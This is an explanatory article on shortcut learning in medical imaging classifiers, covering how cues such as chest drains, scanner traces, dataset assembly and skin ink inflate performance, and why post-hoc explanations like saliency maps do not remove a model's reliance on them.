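# Shortcut features in medical imaging models, and why explaining a model after training does not remove them

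## How an image classifier learns, and what a shortcut is

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to base its output on a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but that the developers did not mean it to use. In medical imaging, the cue often comes from medical care rather than the disease, such as a tube, a ruler laid beside a mole, or a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray. A model that relies on such a cue can do well in testing and then fail on patients who have the disease without the cue.

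Researchers have known about shortcuts in medical imaging models for years, and they still find signs of them in current models. One response is to explain a model's output after training, for instance with a heat map of the image regions that influenced it most. Such an explanation may expose a shortcut, but it does not remove it. Understanding why, and why shortcuts persist although developers know about them, starts with what training does.

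### A classifier for collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out and is usually easy to see on an X-ray. Hospitals also X-ray patients after treatment, so their archives contain many images of collapsed lungs with a drain already in place. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found a drain in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in their test set, which came from NIH-CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They noted that an untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas a treated one is usually benign, so a program that mainly finds drained lungs finds patients who have already been diagnosed.

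A developer might train a classifier on such an archive to give each X-ray a score between 0 and 1 for pneumothorax. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained classifiers for this task on CheXpert, another public collection. Their set-up is ordinary enough to use as an example.

The X-ray enters the model as a grid of brightness values, here 512 by 512. Most of the model is an image encoder, in this case a network called DenseNet-121. It is a stack of layers, each of which computes patterns from the previous layer's output, starting with edges and textures and moving on to larger structures. The encoder produces a representation, a list of about a thousand numbers that stands in for the image. A final layer turns this list into a score. In the simplest design, it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts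 the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers in the representation stand for. If some combination of them rises whenever a tube crosses the chest, the final layer can give that combination a large weight, just as it can for a combination that rises when the edge of a collapsed lung is visible.

At the start of training the scores are close to useless. The developer measures how wrong they are with a number called the loss. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. For a patient with a pneumothorax, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, so confident errors produce a large loss. Gradient descent then adjusts the model to reduce the loss. For a small batch of images (32 at a time in the CheXpert experiments), a computer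 works out whether raising or lowering each adjustable number in the network would reduce the loss, and moves each number a small step in that direction. It repeats this for every batch; Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues went through their training images ten times.

The name for the whole procedure is empirical risk minimisation (ERM): choose the parameters that make the average loss on the training data as small as possible. In notation close to that of Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, with an encoder $f$ that has parameters $\theta$ and a final layer $C$ that has parameters $\psi$, it reads

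$$(\theta^*, \psi^*) = \arg\min_{\theta,\,\psi} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(C_\psi(f_\theta(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ training images, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ the loss. Lungs appear nowhere in this formula. The developer supplies images and labels and leaves open how to get from one to the other, a gap that the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) counts among the reasons why models learn shortcuts at all. If a drain helps to lower the average loss, the procedure has no ground for preferring the lung.

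Developers of many recent systems start with an encoder that somebody else has already trained on a large and varied set of images. They either train it further or freeze it, in which case $\theta$ stays fixed and the minimisation runs over $\psi$ alone. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies that adapted such models and found no consistent ranking among freezing the encoder, updating part of it and updating all of it. A frozen encoder may already carry information about tubes such as the drain, and the new final layer then needs only to put a weight on that information.

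### How developers test the result

A model can reach a low training loss by memorising its training images, so developers judge it on a held-out test set of images not used in training. They usually create this set by splitting one pool of images at random. In *Machine learning for medical imaging*, Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) describe this as common practice but object that the test images should match the patients on whom the hospital will use the model, and a random sample from the training pool may not match them. In the review by Phuntsho and colleagues, only 173 of the 705 studies (24.5%) had confirmed independent external validation, which means testing on data from elsewhere.

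The usual measure of a classifier's performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a high AUROC even if its scores are far too high or too low as probabilities.

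The AUROC is also an average over pairs of patients, so it depends on the mix of patients in the test set. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues scored the same classifiers on 300 healthy X-rays and 300 with a pneumothorax, and varied only which pneumothorax cases they included. The AUROC was 0.85 when all of those cases had a drain, 0.77 when none did, and 0.81, the average of the two, when half did. A developer who sees only the 0.81 cannot tell that the gap exists. The gap suggests that the drain helps the classifiers but does not prove it, because drained lungs may differ from undrained ones in other ways, such as the size of the collapse.

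### Naming the parts of the problem

The core feature in this example is the visible edge of the collapsed lung, with empty space beyond it where lung tissue should be. The drain, by contrast, is an artefact, a trace that equipment, treatment or processing leaves in an image. Some artefacts are hard to see. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) examines traces of JPEG compression, largely imperceptible to people, in large general-purpose image collections. Artefacts can also be harmless. For example, a tube that appears equally often in sick and healthy patients does not help a classifier tell them apart.

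Trouble becomes possible when the artefact and the label go together. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, give the counts for the test portion of NIH-CXR14:

| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,692 (aligned) | 973 (misaligned) |
| No pneumothorax | 10,494 (misaligned) | 12,437 (aligned) |

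About 63% of the X-rays with a pneumothorax show a drain, against 46% of those without. These figures are rough, because people without medical training labelled the drains in the diseased cases and a neural network labelled them in the healthy ones. When Pedersen and colleagues checked five images, three had a drain that the labels lacked. The share among diseased cases is also lower than the 80% that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported from a radiologist's labels. Even so, the table shows how the cue and the label can agree or disagree. In aligned cases they agree as they usually do in training, so a diseased lung has a drain and a healthy one does not. In misaligned cases they disagree, as with a collapsed lung that has not been drained or a healed lung whose drain is still in place. A classifier that relied only on the drain would get every aligned case right and every misaligned case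 wrong.

The link between drain and label is a spurious correlation, which means it holds in the data at hand but need not hold elsewhere. The link has a real cause, since the drain is there to treat the collapse, but it depends on when the X-ray is taken. In an emergency department, patients X-rayed before treatment have the same disease but no drain. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* stresses that what counts as spurious also depends on the task. For a program that checks the position of tubes, the drain would be the core feature.

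In causal terms, the drain is a mediator because it lies on the path from the disease to the image, although people often call it a confounder. *Surgical data science* quotes a definition of confounding that expressly excludes mediators. A confounder is a variable that influences both the label and the image, or which patients enter the dataset, and so creates a spurious correlation. Intensive care would qualify because patients there are more likely to suffer a collapsed lung, for example from mechanical ventilation, and their X-rays look different because staff take them at the bedside with a portable machine. Age may be another confounder, since it affects both the risk of many diseases and how a chest looks. A developer who adjusted for every confounder in the archive would still have to deal with the drain.

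The drain becomes a shortcut feature only when the model's output depends on it. The cue must also predict the label in the training data and not be the kind of evidence of disease the model is meant to use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularized the general idea. It grouped scattered failures under one name and noted that older research had described the same problem as dataset bias or as the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioners' faces. The paper illustrated the problem with a small network that sorted pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to guessing once the shapes moved, because it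 had learned position instead of shape. The paper defined shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail under harder conditions. The 2024 survey instead defined them by the model's use of a spurious correlation, so a shortcut can exist before anyone has run the test that exposes it.

A classifier can rely on a shortcut without making a statistical mistake. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) point out that when the core feature and the shortcut are correlated, even the best possible classifier for that data relies on the shortcut to some degree. They therefore count only reliance beyond that optimum as bias. But a classifier that is optimal for a hospital's archived images can still fail on the next patient who arrives without a drain.

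### A cue in the representation is not yet a cue in the diagnosis

In the strict sense, a model relies on a cue if its output changes when the cue changes and everything else stays fixed. For example, it relies on the tube in an X-ray if erasing the tube and leaving every other pixel alone would lower the score. A cue meets the weaker condition of being encoded if it can be read out of the model's internal representation, whether or not the diagnosis depends on it. The standard check for encoding is a linear probe, a small extra layer trained on a frozen model's representation to predict the cue.

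Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, showed that classifiers can encode a feature to a similar degree but differ greatly in how much they appear to rely on it. They trained classifiers to detect effusion (fluid around the lung) on chest X-rays, froze them, and trained a new output to predict the patient's age. Its average error was 11.9 years, against 13.6 for always guessing the mean, so the classifiers had encoded some information about age without being trained to. The team then compared classifiers from which age could be predicted about equally well, with errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. When sick and healthy patients in the training data had the same age profile, performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age. When the team had exaggerated the age difference between the two groups, it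 varied by 47%. Uneven performance across ages is only an indirect sign of reliance on age, but the two figures should have been close if encoding alone determined reliance.

In a newer experiment, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026, *ICON decomposition*) inserted the image of a microscope lens into photographs of skin lesions and traced it through the layers of two classifiers. One had been trained without the lens, and the other with the lens in 40% of the melanoma images. When shown pictures containing the lens, both classifiers encoded it in their early layers, as expected of anything visible in the input, so a probe on an early layer would have flagged both. In the classifier trained without the lens, the signal faded several layers before the output, while in the other it remained large all the way to the score.

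### What people want from an explanation

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output, computed after training without changing the model. The most important kind for images is the saliency map, which scores each pixel or region by its influence on the output. For a patient with a drain, the map might be brightest along the tube.

The map gives evidence of whether the classifier relies on the drain, though the quality of that evidence depends on the method that produced the map. Judging the classifier takes more than one map, because each map covers a single image. *RoentMod* (2025), which presents a tool for editing chest X-rays to expose shortcuts, notes that experts have to review large sets of maps by hand.

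An explanation persuades if it affects what the reader does next. A radiologist may overrule the score, a hospital may decide not to buy the software, or a developer may retrain the model. Whether an explanation persuades is separate from whether it reveals what the classifier relies on. A map that highlights the lung can reassure a doctor about a classifier that actually relies on the tube, and an accurate map can have no effect because nobody reads the report it appears in.

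Neither of these changes the model. A post-hoc method leaves $\theta^*$ and $\psi^*$ from the ERM formula unchanged, so the same X-ray still gets the same score. Reliance on a shortcut falls only through mitigation, which is any change to the data, the training, the model or its output that someone makes to reduce that reliance. An explanation can lead a developer to make such a change. Researchers have also included explanations in the training loss, as Müller and Berens note in their overview of mitigation methods, but those explanations affect the parameters during training and so are no longer post-hoc.

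## How shortcuts get into medical images

A chest drain appears on an X-ray because a doctor has already diagnosed a collapsed lung. Other cues become linked to a disease because hospitals differ in their equipment and in how sick their patients are, because researchers combine images from unrelated collections, or because doctors mark suspicious patches of skin. The cause of the link determines where it fails. A cue that comes from one hospital's equipment is useless at the next hospital, but drains accompany collapsed lungs wherever doctors treat them.

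Causal graphs can describe these routes as variables joined by arrows, each running from a cause to its effect. In the graph a developer has in mind, the disease changes the body and the body changes the image. A shortcut becomes available when another path connects the label to the image without passing through the visible signs of the disease.

### Hospitals with different equipment and different patients

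A hospital's scanners, processing software and technicians' markers affect how its images look. The hospital also influences how likely a patient is to have the disease, because hospitals attract different patients. In a causal graph, the hospital therefore has one arrow to the image and another to the label, which makes it a confounder. A model that recognises the hospital can make a fair guess at the diagnosis without using the lungs.

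Zech, Badgeley and colleagues documented this route early on in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient care network in Indiana. The share labeled with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Part of this gap came from differences between the patients, since most of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of the Indiana patients were outpatients. Another part probably came from the software that labeled Mount Sinai's X-rays from radiology reports, which counted pneumonia even when the radiologist had only raised it as a possibility, so the label could depend on the hospital even when the disease did not differ.

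The team trained a network on pooled X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai. It reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. When tested on each hospital separately, it scored just 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The pooled score can be higher than both because AUROC measures how often a model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one. Many of these pairs in the pooled test set consist of a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH, and knowing the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

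To isolate the effect, Zech and colleagues built five artificial datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every dataset, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the datasets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
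| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on images from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did on images from Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because that test set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but they fell whichever hospital had the excess of cases. Pooling data clearly inflated the model's score at the training hospitals, but the experiment does not show that pooling is always harmful. In the original comparison, the pooled model scored 0.815 in Indiana, which was, if anything, higher than the 0.725 and 0.756 of the models trained on one hospital.

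A separate network also identified the hospital correctly for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right were an especially strong cue, but cropping them out would have left most of the evidence in place. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

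### Datasets assembled from separate sources

Researchers can also create a correlation that doesn't exist in any hospital. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so many developers took positive cases from a new collection and negative ones from an older collection. In the causal graph, the label determines which collection an image comes from, and the collection determines its markers, cropping and processing. Anything that distinguishes the two collections predicts the label perfectly. Some developers took their comparison cases of ordinary pneumonia from a collection of children's X-rays, so a model could have separated many of the COVID-19 cases from the pneumonia cases by the patients' age.

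DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical dataset of this kind. The negatives came from NIH-CXR14, and the positives came from GitHub-COVID, a repository of 408 X-rays collected from scientific publications and websites. For comparison, they assembled a second dataset from the Valencia region of Spain, with negatives from PadChest and positives from BIMCV-COVID-19+. They trained models on each dataset and tested them on both.

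All the models did extremely well on new images from their own dataset and poorly on images from the other one. DeGrave and colleagues report average AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on the models' own datasets, against 0.76 and 0.70 on the other. The trade magazine Imaging Technology News (2021) reported that accuracy had fallen by half, which is a little misleading because only the AUROC's margin above the chance level of 0.5 fell by roughly that much. Simpler networks had the same problem. The gap also remained when Spanish patients were counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, which makes it less likely that the models failed merely because the Spanish patients had milder disease.

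The strongest evidence comes from experiments that changed the cue directly. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left/right markers between an X-ray that was positive for COVID-19 and one that was negative. The model's output for the negative image rose from log odds of −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to almost exactly one half, with no change to the lungs. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. The team also moved the shoulders of a patient without COVID-19 to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive collection. This raised the score by more than random patches did, but the model still gave the patient a probability of less than 1%. Both results show reliance in the strict sense, but each concerns only a few images and does not measure how much a cue contributes on average.

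The Spanish result surprised the team, who had expected fewer shortcuts in images from one region. But PadChest came from a single hospital, BIMCV-COVID-19+ came from several, and the two datasets covered different periods. The X-ray beam also passed through the patient from front to back in 58.1% of the COVID-19 images, compared with 4.7% of the negatives. Staff use this view more often for sicker patients.

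DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. They reasoned that half of the performance had disappeared on the other dataset, and that some of the rest could come from shortcuts that work in both datasets, such as the direction of the beam or the patient's sex. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much those shared shortcuts contributed.

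Later work supports this explanation and suggests that careful collection can avoid much of the problem. In *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task*, Zhang, Tie and colleagues (2022) collected positive and negative X-rays from the same five hospitals over the same seven months. Their model scored 0.82 on later patients from those hospitals, 0.81 in Spain, 0.82 in Wisconsin and 0.79 on a collection from several institutions. These scores are far below 0.99 but vary little between sites. The comparison with the earlier models is not exact, because Zhang and colleagues excluded X-rays without a visible abnormality. The model was also not good enough for diagnosis, since it missed about half of the positive X-rays at the chosen threshold.

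The Spanish test set in that experiment came from the same BIMCV project, but this time the negatives did as well. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* took a different approach and built networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. If such a network can tell positives from negatives, the dataset contains that shortcut. The paper reports differences in sharpness and contrast between positives and negatives in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in BIMCV or two other datasets curated by medical professionals. The test covers only the shortcuts it was built for, but the results suggest that the problem with the earlier Spanish dataset lay less in the COVID-19 images than in the negatives that the researchers had paired with them.

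### Care that follows suspicion

Routine hospital care also creates shortcuts. How ill a patient seems affects where, how and when staff take an X-ray. Portable X-rays at the bedside often have the beam running from front to back, and patients in intensive care may have monitoring leads across the chest. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023), in *"Shortcuts" Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence*, give chest tubes and the markers of portable machines in intensive care as typical shortcut features. Assigning scanners at random would reduce the correlations between such features and illness, but it would also make care worse.

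Training and using a model in a single hospital therefore does not make it safe from shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test images. Zech and colleagues discovered why only when they looked through the images by hand. The wards used Konica Minolta machines, while the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, and the archive stored the Fujifilm images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%), so the manufacturer was a clue to the diagnosis.

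The causal chain can be long, as it is with hip fractures. A fracture causes pain, which leads a doctor to suspect a fracture and order an urgent X-ray. The urgency and the department then influence which scanner is used, and the scanner leaves traces in the image. The scanner is a mediator here, like a drain. A fall can be a confounder in the same data, because it can cause a fracture and can also prompt an urgent order even when the hip turns out to be intact.

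In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues used 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed a fracture. They trained models to predict fracture and 19 other things from the image alone, including the patient's age and the time of the scan. All 20 models did better than chance. The AUROC was 0.78 for fracture, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 1.00 for which model of scanner was used. A model that used only records of the hospital's process, such as the department and the scanner, predicted fracture better than the X-ray model did, with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the X-ray brought no improvement.

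The team then tested how much of the image model's AUROC of 0.78 depended on such variables. They could not erase a scanner's traces from every image, so they changed the test set, pairing each X-ray that showed a fracture with one that did not and varying how closely the patients and imaging conditions matched. With randomly chosen controls, the AUROC was 0.77. Matching on age and sex lowered it to 0.76, and adding other patient variables, such as a recent fall, lowered it to 0.67. When the controls also matched on scanner, department and other process variables, it fell to 0.52, which is no better than chance. Matching on demographics alone would have revealed almost none of the model's dependence on these variables.

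Not all fracture models work like this. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching on an earlier model by Gale and colleagues from Adelaide, with fewer variables available, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99. That model first located the hip joint and cropped the image around it, keeping the crop at high resolution. It was also trained on more images, a higher share of which showed fractures.

The Mount Sinai model, by contrast, had only 572 fracture images to learn from. Its design also made a shortcut likely. The team shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, passed it through a frozen encoder trained on everyday photographs, and kept only the ten directions in which the resulting representations varied most. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten directions. Information about a thin fracture line may hardly have reached the final layer, whereas information about the scanner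 certainly did. The experiment shows that a respectable AUROC can come entirely from the hospital's routine, but it probably overstates how much a better model would rely on that routine.

### Marks on the skin

Dermatologists often draw on the skin beside a mole they plan to remove. They do this more often when a mole looks suspicious, as melanomas often do, so ink in a photograph is a sign that the doctor suspected melanoma. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues reported that such ink can raise the melanoma scores a classifier gives to harmless moles.

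Later work on skin cancer found a cue associated with benign lesions instead of malignant ones. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, used 21,804 images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration archive. Coloured patches, used for colour calibration, lay beside the lesion in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. As with the COVID-19 datasets, this split probably comes from how the archive was assembled, with one source contributing both benign lesions and patches. It is too clean to be explained by doctors' suspicions about the lesions.

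Nauta and colleagues trained a standard classifier on these images. They then replaced the patches in benign test images with artificial skin and pasted patches into 361 malignant images without covering the lesions. The edits changed the classifier's output in both groups, and it classified significantly more of the cancers as benign when a patch was present. A coloured patch can therefore make a program miss a cancer, whereas ink, which is correlated with malignancy, can lead to an unnecessary operation on a healthy person.

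### Cues that no reader can see

Developers who know about ink and drains can look for them, but other cues are invisible to people. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from several kinds of medical image, although experts cannot. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, add that networks can classify sex and race from brain scans, which clinicians generally cannot do reliably.

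A patient's characteristics can affect both the image and the label. Sex, for example, affects the body and therefore the image, and it can also affect the risk of a disease. Race can affect the label through unequal access to care, differences between the hospitals that people attend, or differences in how often doctors diagnose them. If these paths produce a correlation in the training data, a model can use the characteristic as a shortcut. But a network's ability to recognise race does not show that a disease model relies on it, just as the ability to recognise age did not show reliance on age in the experiments of Brown and colleagues. Looking for the cue in the image cannot establish whether the model relies on it.

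In 2024, Hill and colleagues trained networks on a deliberately absurd task, predicting from knee X-rays whether people drank beer or ate refried beans. The networks did better than chance. They probably relied on traces that the clinic, the scanner or the patient's sex and background leave in the image, since these also correlate with what people eat and drink. No reader will mistake this result for a medical discovery, but the same performance could easily have passed for one if the label had been a disease with a vaguely plausible connection to the knee.

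### When a cue counts as spurious

Several of the cues above are harder to judge than beans, because they carry real information about whether the patient is ill. A drain is excellent evidence that somebody diagnosed a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). It is a legitimate cue for searching an old archive for patients who once had the condition, and a model that finds drains does part of that job well. In a program meant to alert an emergency department to untreated cases, the same cue is harmful, because it points to patients who have already been treated.

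A model that performs well at other hospitals may still rely on a shortcut. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest drains in both Indiana and New York, so a model that detects the drain can do well in both places. Zech and colleagues warned that models which exploit common medical practice may generalise well and still have little clinical value. Testing at more hospitals will not expose this weakness if all the X-rays were taken after treatment.

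Age poses a different difficulty because it is a true risk factor. Older people break their hips more often, and a model that takes age into account makes better predictions. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that a shortcut through age is "not wrong per se" but is unexpected and not transparent. Whether this matters depends on what the doctor does with the score. In the simplest case, a doctor combines the evidence by multiplying odds:

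$$\text{odds of fracture} = \text{prior odds} \times L_{\text{age}} \times L_{\text{image}}$$

Each $L$ is a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is in patients with a fracture than in those without. The formula is valid only if age and the image score are independent among patients with the same diagnosis. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 30 and the patient's age triples them to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. Suppose also that the X-ray contains no evidence for or against a fracture, but the model's score rises because the bones look old, which triples the odds again. The doctor then gets odds of 3 to 10, or about 23%, because the calculation counts the patient's age twice.

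Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who mistakenly combines the image score with the patient's other data as if they were independent. This gave an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.86 for a model that accounted for their overlap. The loss is small, but AUROC does not measure whether probabilities are inflated, so it understates the harm to a doctor deciding about one patient.

Badgeley and colleagues argue that a fully automatic system, which has no doctor to count the same information twice, can benefit from patient and process variables, and that it does not matter whether anyone knows it is using them. This is defensible for age, although the patient's date of birth would be a more reliable source than the bones. It is much less defensible for the scanner, because the link between scanner and fracture depends on how a particular hospital sends its patients around, and can vanish when the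 hospital buys a new machine or moves its emergency department. Staff who don't know that the model relies on the scanner won't know that the model needs checking after such a change.

The scanner and the priority of the order raise a further problem because both can reflect a clinician's suspicion. Doctors are often right, so it may be reasonable for a program that predicts how many surgical beds a hospital will need tomorrow to use signs of that suspicion. But hospitals also want software that catches fractures doctors overlook, and a model that relies on these signs gives high scores to patients a doctor was already worried about and low scores to patients nobody was worried about. The radiologist may then take the score for a second opinion when it partly repeats the first doctor's.

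So no single list of forbidden cues works for every model. Whether a cue is spurious depends on which patients the model will be used on, at what point in their care, and what the person reading the score already knows. The description "detects hip fractures" doesn't specify any of this, and a developer can't work it out from the image or the label.

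## Why training favours the shortcut

Whether a drain is a legitimate cue depends on how a hospital will use the model, and that information is not available during training. A model can rely on the drain for two reasons. First, the drain may carry information about the label that the lung does not, in which case even a flawless learning procedure would use it. Second, neural networks tend to rely on easily detected cues more than the information in those cues justifies. A better training algorithm could correct this excess, but with the same data the model would still use the drain.

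### What the best possible classifier does with a drain

Suppose that 75% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, as do 25% of patients without a collapsed lung. Researchers have imposed this split on real chest X-rays, but the calculation here is idealised. Seeing a drain multiplies the odds of a collapsed lung by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and seeing no drain multiplies them by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. The odds are therefore nine times higher for a patient with a drain than for an otherwise identical patient without one. On the log-odds scale, where evidence adds instead of multiplying, this is a difference of ln 9, or about 2.2.

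The lung also provides evidence. Assume that a single score summarises it, is normally distributed with the same standard deviation in sick and healthy patients, and is independent of the drain among patients with the same diagnosis. If the two means are $d$ standard deviations apart, the lung evidence alone gives an AUROC of $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.73 corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.87. The average log-odds are then $d^2$, or about 0.75, higher in sick patients than in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of $d$ within each group. The drain makes a difference almost three times as large as this gap.

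The optimal classifier adds the two kinds of evidence. When it compares a sick patient who has a drain with a healthy one who does not, the drain adds 2.2 to the average gap of 0.75. When the sick patient has no drain and the healthy one does, the drain subtracts 2.2. The difference between two patients' scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,d$, or about 1.23, so

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{aligned}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.75 + 2.20}{1.23}\right) \approx 0.99, \qquad \text{AUROC}_{\text{misaligned}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.75 - 2.20}{1.23}\right) \approx 0.12$$

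Given enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising the average loss produces the best possible classifier for this archive. Using the drain raises that classifier's AUROC over all pairs of patients from 0.73 to 0.84. But when one patient has an undrained collapsed lung and the other has a healthy lung with a drain, it gives the healthy patient the higher score 88% of the time.

The result depends heavily on how good the lung evidence is:

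| AUROC from the lung alone | Optimal classifier, all cases | Aligned cases | Misaligned cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

If the lungs in the image showed the diagnosis with certainty, the drain would add no information and the optimal classifier would ignore it. But a model can use only the evidence it can extract, which may be less than a radiologist can see. When shrinking the images blurs the signs of disease, as it may have for the hip fracture model from Mount Sinai, the optimal classifier relies more on which scanner took the image.

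Even a much weaker correlation can make a classifier rank misaligned cases poorly. In the NIH-CXR14 counts from Pedersen and colleagues, the drain changes the log-odds by only 0.72. With the same lung evidence as before, the optimal classifier would score 0.89 on aligned cases and 0.51 on misaligned ones, which is close to chance.

### Cues that are easy to extract

Hermann and colleagues distinguish two properties that affect whether a real network uses a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. An optimal classifier would select features by predictivity alone.

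To vary the two independently, the team generated artificial data. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut and $z_c$ for the core feature:

$$\begin{bmatrix} z_s \\ z_c \end{bmatrix} \Big|\; y \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\!\left(\begin{bmatrix} y\,\mu_s \\ y\,\mu_c \end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{bmatrix}\right), \qquad x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

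The sign of each hidden number predicts the label, and the feature's predictivity is the probability that this prediction is right. The network receives $x$ instead of the hidden numbers. In $x$, a list of 100 numbers, each feature lies along its own random direction, $w_s$ or $w_c$, and is multiplied by an amplification factor, $\alpha_s$ or $\alpha_c$. Amplification represents a feature that is large, high in contrast or repeated across the input. It adds no information, because dividing by the factor would undo it. The team also varied availability by passing a feature through random nonlinear layers, which made it harder to recover.

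After training, the researchers tested the network on a regular grid of 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$. They measured how closely its decisions followed the sign of the shortcut and how closely they followed the sign of the core feature. The difference is the network's reliance on the shortcut, on a scale from −1 to 1. The shortcut bias is this reliance minus that of the optimal classifier, so it leaves out everything the drain calculation explains.

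The core feature had a predictivity of 0.9 throughout. When the shortcut was equally predictive but more amplified, the networks relied on it more than the optimal classifier did. This bias also appeared when the shortcut's predictivity was only 0.85 and its amplification was 64 times that of the core feature. For those values, the best linear rule weights the core feature about two and a half times as heavily as the shortcut. In one example that the paper plots, the trained network had a bias of 0.53. High amplification can therefore outweigh a disadvantage in predictivity.

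Using the setting of 0.85 and 64, the team found that the bias grew with the number of layers and was larger with nonlinear activation functions, the steps between layers that let a network compute more than a weighted sum. Purely linear networks had relatively little bias, but one nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it.

Hermann and colleagues also prove a version of this contrast, but only for two-layer networks. They assume the network is so wide that it trains like kernel regression, a simpler method that compares examples by a fixed measure of similarity. They also assume little variation within each class and approximate the similarity measure by a polynomial. Under these conditions, a linear network has no bias towards more available features. A network with ReLU activation, which replaces negative values by zero, always favours the more available of two equally predictive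 features, though the theorem does not give the size of this bias.

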